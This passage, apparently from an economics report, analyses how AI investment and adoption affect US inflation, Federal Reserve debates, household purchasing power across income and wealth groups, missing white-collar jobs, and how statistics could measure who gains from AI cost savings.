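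Other versions give implausible results. When Abo-Zaid used only the productive capacity measure, AI's estimated contribution to inflation since 2014 was 1.8 to 2.5 points a year. That would be most or all of the inflation in the period, which averaged about 2.5 percent by the GDP deflator, the price index Abo-Zaid used. The estimate is probably this high because the measure counts all software and computers as AI, including ordinary office systems bought years before ChatGPT. Any series that grew steadily while prices were rising could produce a positive contribution.

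The margin of error Abo-Zaid reports, from 0.12 to 0.28 points, is also too narrow because it reflects how much the index's growth varied from quarter to quarter but leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated coefficient. Abo-Zaid describes the results as associations, not causal effects.

Goldman's estimate is the better guide to household costs because it uses consumer prices and identifies the products responsible. The GDP deflator includes the price of data centers, which households don't buy, and excludes the imported phones and laptops they do buy. The two estimates are similar in size, but they cover different prices and periods, so the similarity doesn't confirm either one.

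### The debate at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve officials mostly agree that AI investment is raising some prices now, but they disagree about how long that will last and what it means for interest rates. Interest rates can also affect households through borrowing costs. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a new $300,000 mortgage costs about $750 in the first year, roughly four times Goldman's $180.

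Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in May 2026, argued before taking office that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force" (Axios). In this view, AI lets the economy produce more with the same resources, so the Fed can keep rates low without causing inflation. In his first testimony as chairman, he said AI spending would probably raise measured prices over the next 12 months (Axios, *Warsh*). But he expects supply to respond, and he doesn't consider a one-time rise in prices necessarily inflationary.

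Even if AI raises prices only once, by 0.3 percent, and inflation then returns to normal, a household that spends $60,000 a year pays $180 more every year until its pay catches up or those prices fall. Warsh's argument would look wrong if memory and electricity prices kept climbing after new chip factories and power plants opened, or if the increases spread to wages and services that have little to do with AI. So far they do not seem to have spread to labor costs, since unit labor costs rose only 1.8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

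Cook and John Williams, president of the New York Fed, stress the demand from the AI buildout. Williams has said that the buildout is increasing demand for electricity and certain goods, and that the higher costs are starting to affect prices. Phillips cites forecasts that the largest American cloud companies are on track to invest $800 billion in 2026 and may invest $1.1 trillion in 2027. If spending grows that much while price growth for electronics, power and construction returns to normal, supply will have kept up and the concern about prices will have been exaggerated.

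Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argues that the right policy depends on whether people expect the productivity boom. In the mid-1990s few did, and Alan Greenspan, then Fed chairman, could resist calls for higher rates because output was growing faster than people realized. By 1999 companies and investors were counting on the boom and spending accordingly, and the Fed raised rates. Goolsbee worries that 2026 is more like 1999. An investor who buys a boat with gains on Nvidia shares adds to demand before AI has made boats cheaper to build.

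Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan, economists at the St. Louis Fed, have modeled this mechanism. According to Abo-Zaid's summary, they found that expected productivity gains from AI can raise inflation before any of them arrive, and that the effect is larger and lasts longer if the Fed keeps rates low. Goolsbee's argument would weaken if inflation fell while share prices and AI investment kept rising. Some evidence already counts against the part of the argument about households, since Carroll saw consumer spending slowing in the spring even as investment grew.

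Alberto Musalem of the St. Louis Fed is more cautious, arguing that relying on future productivity to solve today's inflation would be risky. The evidence against his view would be productivity growth that stayed high for several years, was clearly strongest among firms using AI, and held down their prices. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed is optimistic about AI but wants more proof, because the companies she talks to say they have not yet seen the gains.

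If falling token prices stop AI companies' revenue from growing, the companies may cut back on data centers, which would reduce demand for memory, power and construction. Lower electronics prices would then be a sign of weaker AI investment, not proof that AI had made the economy more productive.

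## Which households gain

AI may be adding about $180 a year to a household's costs, but that figure assumes the household buys what the average household buys. Households buy different things and get their income from different sources, so the same AI shock can make one of them richer and another poorer. For small changes, the percentage change in a household's purchasing power is roughly

(pay share × change in pay) + (capital share × change in capital income) + (transfer share × change in transfers) − (the sum, over everything it buys, of spending share × change in price)

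The first three shares are fractions of the household's income. Capital income means dividends, interest and business profits. Transfers are government payments such as public pensions and food assistance.

### Three households and one shock

Suppose AI makes software, accounting, banking and lessons 10 percent cheaper than they would otherwise be, and data centers make electricity and electronics 5 percent more expensive. Housing prices do not change. Everything else gets 0.4 percent cheaper, as in the earlier example, where firms pass on half of what they save on business services. Pay in exposed office jobs falls 2 percent, other pay stays the same, and dividends rise 8 percent. The public pension follows the average household's prices. These figures and the shares in the table are assumptions, not forecasts.

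| | Renter in an exposed office job | Retiree on a public pension | Owner of a large share portfolio | Average household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $60,000 | $24,000 | $500,000 | |
| Source of income | 100% pay | 100% transfers | 80% dividends, 20% other pay | |
| Spending on software, accounting, banking, lessons | 1% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Spending on electricity and electronics | 4% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
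| Spending on housing | 40% | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Spending on everything else | 55% | 53% | 69% | 60% |
| Change in income | −2.00% | −0.14% | +6.40% | |
| Change in prices paid | −0.12% | −0.01% | −0.58% | −0.14% |
| Change in purchasing power | −1.88% | −0.13% | +6.98% | |
| In dollars a year | −$1,128 | −$31 | +$34,880 | |

The combined purchasing power of the three households rises 5.8 percent, although two of them lose. Lower prices save the renter only $72 a year, so any pay cut larger than 0.12 percent leaves the renter worse off. If the AI boom had raised the price of the owner's shares, the owner could also sell some, but the formula leaves out that gain because it counts only income.

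The retiree loses because the pension follows the average household's prices, which fall slightly, while the retiree's own prices hardly change. Passing on more of the saving through lower prices would not help the retiree. If pay and dividends stayed the same and everything else became 2 percent cheaper, the renter would gain $600 a year and the owner $8,400, but the retiree would lose $58. This is because the pension would grow 1.1 percent less than without AI, while the retiree's prices would be only 0.86 percent lower.

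The yearly increase in American Social Security benefits follows a price index for urban wage earners, who buy different things from retirees. When AI lowers that index, the increase is smaller and the government keeps most of the saving. People who have not yet retired do better, because their first benefit depends on average wages in the economy.

### Inflation by income group

The table uses an average basket, but BLS can measure how spending differs by income. In 2021 the poorest fifth of urban households spent 14.8 percent of their budget on rent and 11.1 percent on groceries, while the richest fifth spent 3.8 and 7.1 percent. The richest fifth spent more than twice as large a share on education. The poorest fifth spent about 2 percentage points more of their budget on home energy, so if data centers raised its price by 5 percent, their inflation rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage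 points more than the richest fifth's.

The CPI is a weak measure of the inflation that the poorest households face because BLS weights products by total spending, so households that spend more count for more. The richest fifth accounts for 33 percent of the spending behind the index and the poorest fifth for 11 percent. As a result, the CPI has tracked the inflation of the second-richest fifth most closely.

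BLS also calculates research indexes for each fifth of urban households, with monthly figures that begin in December 2005. It ranks households by income divided by the square root of the number of people, so a family of four on $80,000 counts the same as a single person on $40,000. It then combines the ordinary CPI prices using each group's spending shares.

| Measure | Period | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
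|---|---|---|---|
| BLS research CPI | 2006–2023 | 2.66% a year | 2.38% a year |
| BLS research chained CPI | 2006–2022 | 2.50% | 2.09% |
| Jaravel's CPI by income | 2000–2023 | 2.76% | 2.47% |
| PCE index by income | 2000–2023 | 2.28% | 2.21% |

At the rates in the first row, a basket that cost $100 at the start of 2006 cost the poorest fifth $160 by the end of 2023 and the richest fifth $153. The poorest fifth's inflation rate was 1.38 points higher than the richest fifth's in August 2008 but 0.31 points lower in February 2016.

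The last two rows come from *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity* (Gindelsky and Martin, 2025), which compares its own PCE results with economist Xavier Jaravel's CPI figures. In the PCE index, the largest inflation gap between any two fifths of households is 0.13 percentage points a year, and after 2012 the richest tenth had higher inflation than the poorest tenth. The main cause is financial services and insurance, which make up 11 percent of the richest fifth's PCE spending and 4.5 percent of the poorest fifth's. Their prices rose 3.4 percent a year.

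The CPI figures are the better guide to what households can afford, because the PCE index includes health care that governments and employers buy and unbilled bank charges that BEA infers from interest rates. But the CPI leaves out investment fees, which wealthy households pay. AI could widen the gap between the two indexes, because BEA's new method for investment management can record time saved with AI as a price increase. Most of that increase would appear in the richest households' index.

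In June, BEA (2026) began publishing a PCE price index for each tenth of households. The BLS indexes are less current. BLS plans to release them each March, according to its *R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage*, but in mid-2026 the series still ended in December 2024, too early to show most of what AI may have done to prices.

All of these indexes apply the same price changes within a category to rich and poor households. Suppose an online service cuts the price of a simple tax return from $100 to $40, while an adviser to wealthy families keeps charging $2,000. The index assigns both groups of clients the same average price change, although only the online service's clients have saved anything.

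In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2018), Jaravel used barcode data, which identify individual products, to study American retail from 2004 to 2015. He found that quality-adjusted prices rose about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones, more than twice the gap in the BLS research CPI. The number of high-income shoppers was growing, so firms introduced more products for them, and competition from the new products held down the prices of existing ones.

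AI could have the same effect if firms use it to develop products for their fastest-growing group of customers. It could also have the opposite effect, since a free chatbot can give basic legal or tax help to people who never paid for any. Jaravel's data cover barcoded goods sold in shops, so they are weak evidence about services.

### Who owns the companies

If firms and their suppliers keep the savings from AI, which households gain depends on who owns shares. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes quarterly estimates of household wealth for five groups, from the bottom half to the top 0.1 percent. Using these accounts, The Motley Fool reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the top 1 percent held 50 percent of equities and the top 10 percent held 87 percent. The bottom half held 1.1 percent, and the households in between held about 12 percent.

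Baker estimates that the rise in the profit share since the end of 2024 is worth an average of $3,300 a year per household. The table divides the total among households in proportion to stock ownership.

| Households ranked by wealth | Share of equities, Q1 2026 | Extra profit per household |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $73 |
| Next 40 percent | About 12% | About $980 |
| Next 9 percent | 37% | About $13,600 |
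| Top 1 percent | 50% | $165,000 |

These amounts are rough because foreign investors own part of American companies, firms don't pay out all their profits, and AI caused an unknown part of the increase. The accounts also list workplace retirement plans such as 401(k)s separately. Households between the 50th and 90th wealth percentiles hold 39.5 percent of the wealth in those plans, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 50th to 90th Wealth Percentiles*, so they own a larger share of American companies than the table shows.

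The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* count shares in privately held corporations as well as listed ones. A family that owns an incorporated accounting firm therefore appears as a shareholder, and the family's wealth rises if the firm keeps its savings from AI. The top 0.1 percent held $13.3 trillion of equities in the first quarter of 2026, $2.0 trillion more than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. The $13.3 trillion was roughly 20 times what the bottom half held.

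Taxes could pass much more of a company's profits to the bottom half of households than dividends do. If a company earns an extra $100 and pays the 21 percent federal rate, $79 is left for shareholders, and the bottom half's portion is 87 cents. If the government spent the $21 equally on every household, the bottom half would get $10.50. But the government doesn't have to spend it that way, and in 2025 Congress cut food assistance and Medicaid, two of the programs that poorer households depend on most.

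### Income by group in 2025

BEA also estimates how personal income is distributed among households. Its 2025 figures in *Distribution of Personal Income* are nowcasts, which use machine learning to predict each group's share before tax and survey data are complete.

| Households ranked by income | Share of personal income, 2025 | Growth in 2025, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 5.2% | 4.1% |
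| Second fifth | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Middle fifth | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Richest fifth | 52.7% | 4.6% |

Income after inflation grew 1.5 percent for the poorest fifth of households, 2.7 percent for the middle three fifths and 2.0 percent for the richest fifth, according to Equitable Growth (2026), a think tank that studies inequality. Its figures before and after inflation show that it used the same inflation rate, about 2.6 percent, for every group. The CPI research suggests that inflation is usually 0.3 points higher for the poorest fifth. With that higher rate, the group's real income would have grown 1.2 percent.

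Income growth at the top could be slow despite record profits and a $10 trillion rise in the value of households' shares in 2025 because personal income excludes capital gains and the profits that companies retain. Realtime Inequality, a website created by economists at the University of California, Berkeley, divides up all national income and assigns retained profits to the companies' owners, so it is better for finding out who captured a gain. BEA's measure is closer to what households can spend, although it too counts some income they cannot spend freely, such as Medicare and Medicaid benefits.

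Growth in capital income can offset faster wage growth for lower-income households, as it did in the years before 2025. Between 2019 and 2024, wages in the bottom 90 percent of households grew about half a percentage point a year faster than between 2000 and 2019, while wages in the top tenth grew more slowly than before. But the top tenth's interest and dividend income rose nearly 4 percent a year, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*. The top tenth received 36 percent of disposable personal income in 2024, the most since the data began. AI may have contributed to the top tenth's gains by raising share prices and dividends, but interest rates also rose sharply in those years.

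Wage gains at the bottom have also faded. *Rising Inequality at the Bottom* (O'Trakoun, 2026), with data up to the third quarter of 2025, shows that weekly earnings of the lowest-paid tenth of workers have grown more slowly than median earnings since 2023. Households generally had a weak start to 2026, with personal income falling 0.76 percent in the six months to May, apparently after inflation, according to Equitable Growth's *Personal Income in the United States nudges up in May* (2026).

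### People with no pay to measure

Someone who loses an office job, or never gets one, can lose far more than the renter in the example, who kept their job. If a graduate who would have earned $30 an hour in an office takes a $20 job elsewhere, their pay is a third lower, and no plausible fall in prices could make up for it. Average hourly compensation doesn't show this loss because it covers only people in work and doesn't follow individuals. It can even rise, as it did at the accounting practice when the juniors left.

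A November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, tried to count the white-collar jobs missing from the US economy. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. It would have about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more, if employment had continued along its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that employers are mostly failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

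If each missing job would have paid $60,000, American workers are losing $90 billion a year, or about half a percent of all employee compensation. If everyone who would have held one of those jobs found other work at $40,000, the loss would be $30 billion. The growth in other jobs suggests that many found work, but nobody has matched the missing jobs to particular people.

The estimate of 1.5 million depends heavily on the assumed path. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a similar calculation, based on hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019, that found 2.3 million missing jobs. The difference may come partly from how each calculation defined office work, but the period also matters. Employers hired unusually fast in the 2010s, which were almost entirely a recovery from a deep recession, while the years from 2005 include the recession itself.

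Economists made the same kind of calculation for the whole economy after the pandemic, when employment seemed to be more than five million jobs below trend. *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2023) argued that this shortfall was overstated because the assumed trend was unrealistic. Part of the job growth before the pandemic came from unemployed people returning to work, which could not have continued indefinitely. The same objection applies to white-collar jobs, but less strongly when the trend starts in 2005.

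The Burning Glass researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. Excess hiring explains the fall since 2023 better than it explains the 1.5 million shortfall. If firms had only corrected for hiring too many people, employment would have returned to its old path, but it ended up 4.5 percent below it. AI probably did not start the decline either, because few firms used it in April 2023. In the decade before then, the main white-collar industries added an average of 49,000 jobs a month, and they have since lost 19,000 a month, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). Axios attributes part of the loss to employers cutting costs in anticipation of AI savings. Workers can therefore lose income before AI lowers any prices.

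The figures on entry-level hiring are more direct evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. The drop is small, and postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, but the difference between industries makes interest rates a less likely cause. The harm to young workers could grow over time, because people who miss their first office job also miss the experience that leads to better-paid ones.

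Replacing this lost income with transfers would protect spending but not careers. Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argues for using revenue from AI gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than relying on cash payments. He expects the tighter job market to raise other workers' pay as well, which would add to the pay part of the formula for people outside the program. Cash payments do this much less directly. The government would still have to collect the money from whoever captured the gains.

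BEA's figures by income group cover all households, including those of people without jobs. But they compare the poorest fifth in one year with the poorest fifth in the next, which contains different people. If a laid-off accountant falls from the second-richest fifth into the poorest, the loss does not appear as a fall in the second-richest fifth's income, because another household takes the accountant's place. Measuring how much displaced workers lose requires data that follow the same people from year to year, such as tax or payroll records.

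## Reading the indicators together

Whether a renter or a shareholder gains from AI depends on how the cost saving is split, and no single statistic measures that split. A very small economy shows why. Its firms make 100 units a year and sell them for $1 each. Workers receive $60, and the other $40 pays for machines, including an ordinary return to the machines' owners. Firms earn nothing beyond that return, so the markup is 1.00. Households buy only what these firms make.

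AI then raises productivity by 10 percent while hours stay the same, so output rises from 100 to 110 units. The extra 10 units could go to several groups.

| Where the gain goes | Price | Money pay | Real pay, in units | Labor share | Markup | Units left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before AI) | $1.00 | $60 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 | 40 |
| Lower prices | $0.91 | $60 | 66 | 60% | 1.00 | 44 |
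| Higher pay | $1.00 | $66 | 66 | 60% | 1.00 | 44 |
| Higher margin | $1.00 | $60 | 60 | 54.5% | 1.10 | 50 |
| Higher AI fee | $1.00 | $60 | 60 | 54.5% | 1.00 | 50 |
| Automation | $0.91 | $50 | 55 | 50% | 1.00 | 55 |

In the "lower prices" row, firms cut their prices by one-eleventh and keep pay the same. In the "higher pay" row, prices stay the same and all incomes rise by 10 percent. In the next two rows, prices and pay both stay the same. The firms keep the extra $10 in one, and an AI supplier with negligible costs charges them $10 for its service in the other. In the last row, machines take over some of the workers' tasks. Competition still pushes the price down to 91 cents, but pay falls to $50.

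### Outcomes that look alike

Whether prices fall or pay rises, workers can buy the same 66 units, and the labor share and markup are the same. Only the price level and money pay differ, and for the economy as a whole those depend largely on the central bank, which would try to prevent a 9 percent fall in prices. The difference matters most to people whose debts or incomes are fixed in dollars. A borrower who owes $10 a year gives up 10 units if pay rises and 11 if prices fall.

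The price and markup columns are identical for lower prices and automation, and they correctly show that firms passed on the whole saving in both cases. But under automation workers can buy 5 fewer units than before AI, and that loss shows up only in data on pay or the labor share.

A higher margin and a higher AI fee differ only in the markup of the firms that use AI, which economists have to estimate. If they keep using the old output elasticity of labor, 0.60, they get a markup of 1.10 in both cases. They also get 1.20 under automation, where the true markup hasn't changed. With a fixed elasticity, a markup estimated from labor costs is a constant divided by the labor share, so it adds no information beyond the labor share itself. The AI supplier's profit is a better way to tell a higher margin from a higher fee.

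That profit may be in another country. If the small economy imports its AI, the $10 fee is an import, and GDP is $110 minus $10, the same as before. Labor's share is still 60 percent and measured productivity has not risen, so the national statistics would show no sign of AI. This matters more in Europe than in the United States, where most of the leading suppliers are based. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) lists residency and economic ownership among the unsolved problems in its plan for measuring AI, *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

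Price, labor share and a correctly estimated markup together distinguish all five outcomes. Real pay adds no information here because households buy what the firms make, so it equals productivity times the labor share. In a real economy, though, these outcomes occur together. Suppose half of the industries follow the "lower prices" row and half the "automation" row, while unrelated inflation raises all prices and pay by 10 percent. The price is back at $1.00, average pay is $60.50, the labor share is 55 percent and the markup is 1.00. These figures almost exactly match the "higher AI fee" row, although AI suppliers have taken none of the gains.

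If firms had instead kept output at 100 units and cut hours and machine use by one-eleventh, the price, hourly pay, labor share and markup would all match the "higher margin" row, but workers as a group would earn $54.50 instead of $60. Only data on hours or employment would show the loss.

### A test that existing data allow

Comparing industries helps with both the mixing and the inflation, because inflation that affects every industry equally cancels out. The next table splits the price of one unit, in cents, into what the firm pays out and what it keeps.

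| Where the gain goes | Price | Pay | Machines | AI fee | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before AI) | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower prices | 91 | 55 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher pay | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher margin | 100 | 55 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| Higher AI fee | 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| Automation | 91 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

(Rounding explains why the last row doesn't add up exactly.)

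If an industry's workers receive their full share of the gain, its costs per unit are the same as before AI, so the test also needs output per hour and hourly pay. This should be rare in a single industry, because employers pay roughly what their workers could earn elsewhere.

Most of these columns already exist in the production account that Highfill and Samuels used, which BEA compiles with BLS. The BEA (2026) update extended it from 2023 to 2024. But the account merges the "machines" and "extra profit" columns into capital income, which is 45 cents under both a higher margin and automation. The price distinguishes the two cases, since it stays at 100 cents with a higher margin and falls to 91 with automation. The account also combines the AI fee with other purchased services.

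The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The Bureau repeats the underlying survey every two weeks and publishes the results by sector and firm size. These data are a much firmer basis for ranking industries by AI use than the 2022 data behind the first BEA studies, when a sector could reach the top quarter with only about 7 percent of its firms using AI. The sectors in the top quarter were information, professional services, management of companies, real estate and, surprisingly, education. With 2018 data, finance replaces education.

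The ranking should use a single round of the survey rather than growth between rounds. The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*), so adoption rates before and after the change are not comparable. Earlier surveys are even harder to combine. In the 2022 data, 24.6 percent of companies did not know whether they used AI, up from 6.7 percent in 2018, so the true adoption rate could have been anywhere from 5 to 30 percent.

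The test also has to leave out the industries that make AI. In the small economy, combining the AI supplier's accounts with those of its customers gives a markup of 1.10, so a higher AI fee would look like a higher margin at the firms that use AI. Highfill and Samuels did not try to separate producers from users because the main AI companies also sell other things. Their AI-intensive group includes the information sector, which contains software publishers and data processing companies. Dropping those few industries would be crude but would leave more than 50 of the 61.

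For each industry, the test would compare the changes in costs, prices, pay and margins since AI arrived with the changes in industries that use little AI. Pass-through is then the relative fall in price divided by the relative fall in cost per unit, and the rest of the cost saving should appear as extra profit. Splitting pay by education would also help, because college graduates should lose ground first if AI takes over office tasks. They account for about two-thirds of the relative fall in labor's cost share that Highfill and Samuels found in AI-intensive industries. Overall, their results show slower price growth, a falling labor share and a rising capital share, which looks most like the automation row. But they rest on only two years of data, from the period of high inflation.

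The test should report pass-through over several horizons, perhaps one, three and five years, because prices may fall more slowly than costs. Suppose AI lowers an industry's costs by 3 percent in one year, and firms cut their prices by 1 percent in that year and in each of the next two. Pass-through is then 33 percent over the first year and 100 percent over all three.

Businesses' own forecasts are another reason for patience. Highfill and Samuels report in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that firms in the Census survey adopted AI more slowly than they had expected at first, then faster, and lately at about the rate they predicted. They also compared firms' stated reasons for using AI with later changes in their industries' production. The link is still unclear, and they suggest that firms may be planning changes that have not yet reached the data. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026)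 found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that executives also perceive larger productivity gains than appear in their firms' measured results.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers' effect was missing from the productivity statistics, and Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years before economists agreed on how much computers had contributed to growth. The statistics caused part of the delay. BEA did not count software as investment until 1999, and BLS expanded its quality adjustments for computer prices only in the late 1990s.

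*Checking for false positives.* The same calculation should find no price gap between the two groups in years when AI could not have mattered. If it also found a gap when AI was assumed to have arrived in 2012, the gap would reflect some lasting difference between office work and the rest of the economy. Running the test with and without 2021 and 2022, and with industries weighted equally and by size, would show how much the result depends on the pandemic and on the choice of weights.

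If AI is lowering prices, prices should also fall more where firms use more of it. In a March 2026 survey of executives, firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee on AI during the year, and manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900 (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*). If savings are proportional to spending, price cuts per employee should be roughly four times as large in professional and business services as in manufacturing.

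The standard error in the BEA study of prices was 0.6 points a year, so the test can detect only effects of about 1.2 points or more. If a professional services firm produces $150,000 of output per employee and AI saves it twice what it spends on the technology, its net saving is 2.3 percent of output. If it passes on half of that, its prices fall by about 1.2 percent, which is barely enough to detect. For a manufacturer with the same output per employee, the price cut would be 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from noise.

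Later data will improve the odds of detecting an effect from AI. If BEA and BLS keep to their schedule, the production account will cover 2025 in spring 2027 and 2026 in spring 2028. Those years matter most because firms expected to raise their AI spending per employee by about half in 2026. Data from 2024 alone would reveal little about the effects of today's models.

### What the statistics lack

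Highfill and Samuels ask for figures on AI spending by industry because the national accounts have no line for AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) illustrate how a firm's AI spending may be recorded as software, research or purchased services, depending on how the firm gets its AI. When AI comes bundled with an office software subscription, its cost is not recorded separately anywhere.

Official work on measuring AI has concentrated on its production. Vipin Arora, BEA's director, divides the task into measuring AI's effects, its use and its production. The new statistics he announced cover production, including data centers, algorithms and energy (Arora (2026)). BEA has since released experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy. The term to search for is "super intelligence", which a presidential order of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to use.

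Production figures would help locate suppliers' profits, but they would not show what an accounting practice pays for AI. SUERF's *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP* explains that BEA builds such accounts by selecting the relevant products from its supply and use tables and estimating what share of each to count. The use tables also record which industries buy each product, so once BEA has isolated AI services, it could in principle extend the accounts to estimate how much each industry spends on them.

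Private and survey data fill some of the gap. In the executive survey, average AI spending was $1,358 per employee in 2025, and firms expected $2,068 in 2026, but more than half expected to spend no more than $200. The median Ramp customer spent a similar amount, $16.32 in October, or about $196 a year. The agreement is encouraging, although the survey also counts training, hardware and technical support, which Ramp's data exclude.

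The averages are less reliable. Barrero and colleagues capped the most extreme answers, and without the cap the 2026 average would have been $3,108. An industry's average could therefore depend on whether one very heavy spender was in the sample. Ramp's customers are also unusual. In July, 56 percent of them paid for AI, compared with 22 percent of firms in the Census survey, according to TechInformed. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a better combination, an index of AI use by sector and region that would combine official surveys with AI companies' usage records, if those companies agreed to share them.

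Quality-adjusted AI prices help show whether an industry's spending on AI rose because it used more AI or because the price went up, which have opposite implications for who is gaining. Suppose AI makes up 1 percent of an industry's costs and its spending on AI rises 50 percent in a year. If AI of a given quality became 40 percent cheaper, as Zhu estimated from list prices, the industry is using 2.5 times as much AI. A statistician who assumed a constant price would record only 1.5 times as much. This would add about half a percentage point to the industry's measured total factor productivity growth, crediting the industry with an improvement that its AI supplier made.

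The closest official price index is the revised one BEA uses for consumer software. It has no separate component for AI, and it measures prices paid by households rather than firms.

Even a good average price would miss some of the gains that AI suppliers capture. The production account assumes that every industry pays the same price for a given input. If an AI supplier charged law firms more than bakeries for the same service because lawyers' time is worth more, it would be taking part of the law firms' savings, but the account would record the higher price as greater use of AI. Detecting this would require contract prices, which suppliers mostly keep private.

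*Linked data on firms' costs and prices.* The ideal data would track each firm's AI spending, unit costs, prices, pay and profit for several years. Firms in the same industry face similar energy costs and tariffs, so comparing them would avoid much of the confounding in comparisons between industries. The studies of Belgian and French manufacturers show that this is feasible when a government lets researchers combine its records. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys roughly 230,000 employers a year about their technology and BLS collects prices from producers, but researchers would need the two agencies to match their files.

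One partial substitute is the survey of finance chiefs behind the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, in which the same firms report their AI investment, sales growth and price growth. The appendix also compares firms' year-ahead forecasts with their later reports, a valuable check because most surveys record only plans. But the data are self-reported, and a finance chief may not know how much of a fall in unit cost came from AI.

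Linked data could also be misleading. In the example of the four accounting practices, the first to adopt AI brought down the price at all four. Economists comparing the adopter with its rivals would therefore see the same prices but a much higher margin at the adopter, and could wrongly conclude that it had kept all the gains. They would need to compare firms to see which ones are saving money, and whole industries to see how AI affects the prices buyers pay.

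*Measures of what a service achieves.* For many services, as Soto and colleagues note, statisticians infer output from revenue, so an error in the price index also causes errors in measured output and productivity. Coyle and Poquiz argue for statistics based on tasks and outcomes instead. For a tax practice, that could mean counting completed returns, the errors in them and the deductions they missed, whether a person or a machine did the work. An economist could then tell whether a cheaper return was also a worse one.
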